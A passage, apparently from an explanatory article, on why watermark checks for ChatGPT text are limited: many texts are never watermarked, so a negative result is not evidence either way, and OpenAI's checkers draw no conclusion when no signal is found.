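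The table also assumes that all ChatGPT text was watermarked when it was generated. Under OpenAI's plan, a student outside the EU gets no watermark in ChatGPT, and neither does someone who uses an app whose developer left the API setting off. For those texts, a negative result is not evidence either way about whether ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI's public image checker already draws no conclusion when it finds no signal, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI's help page lists reasons why a file from its own tools might have no signal, including that the file came from an unsupported product, predates the marking or lost its mark through editing. All of these can apply to text as well.
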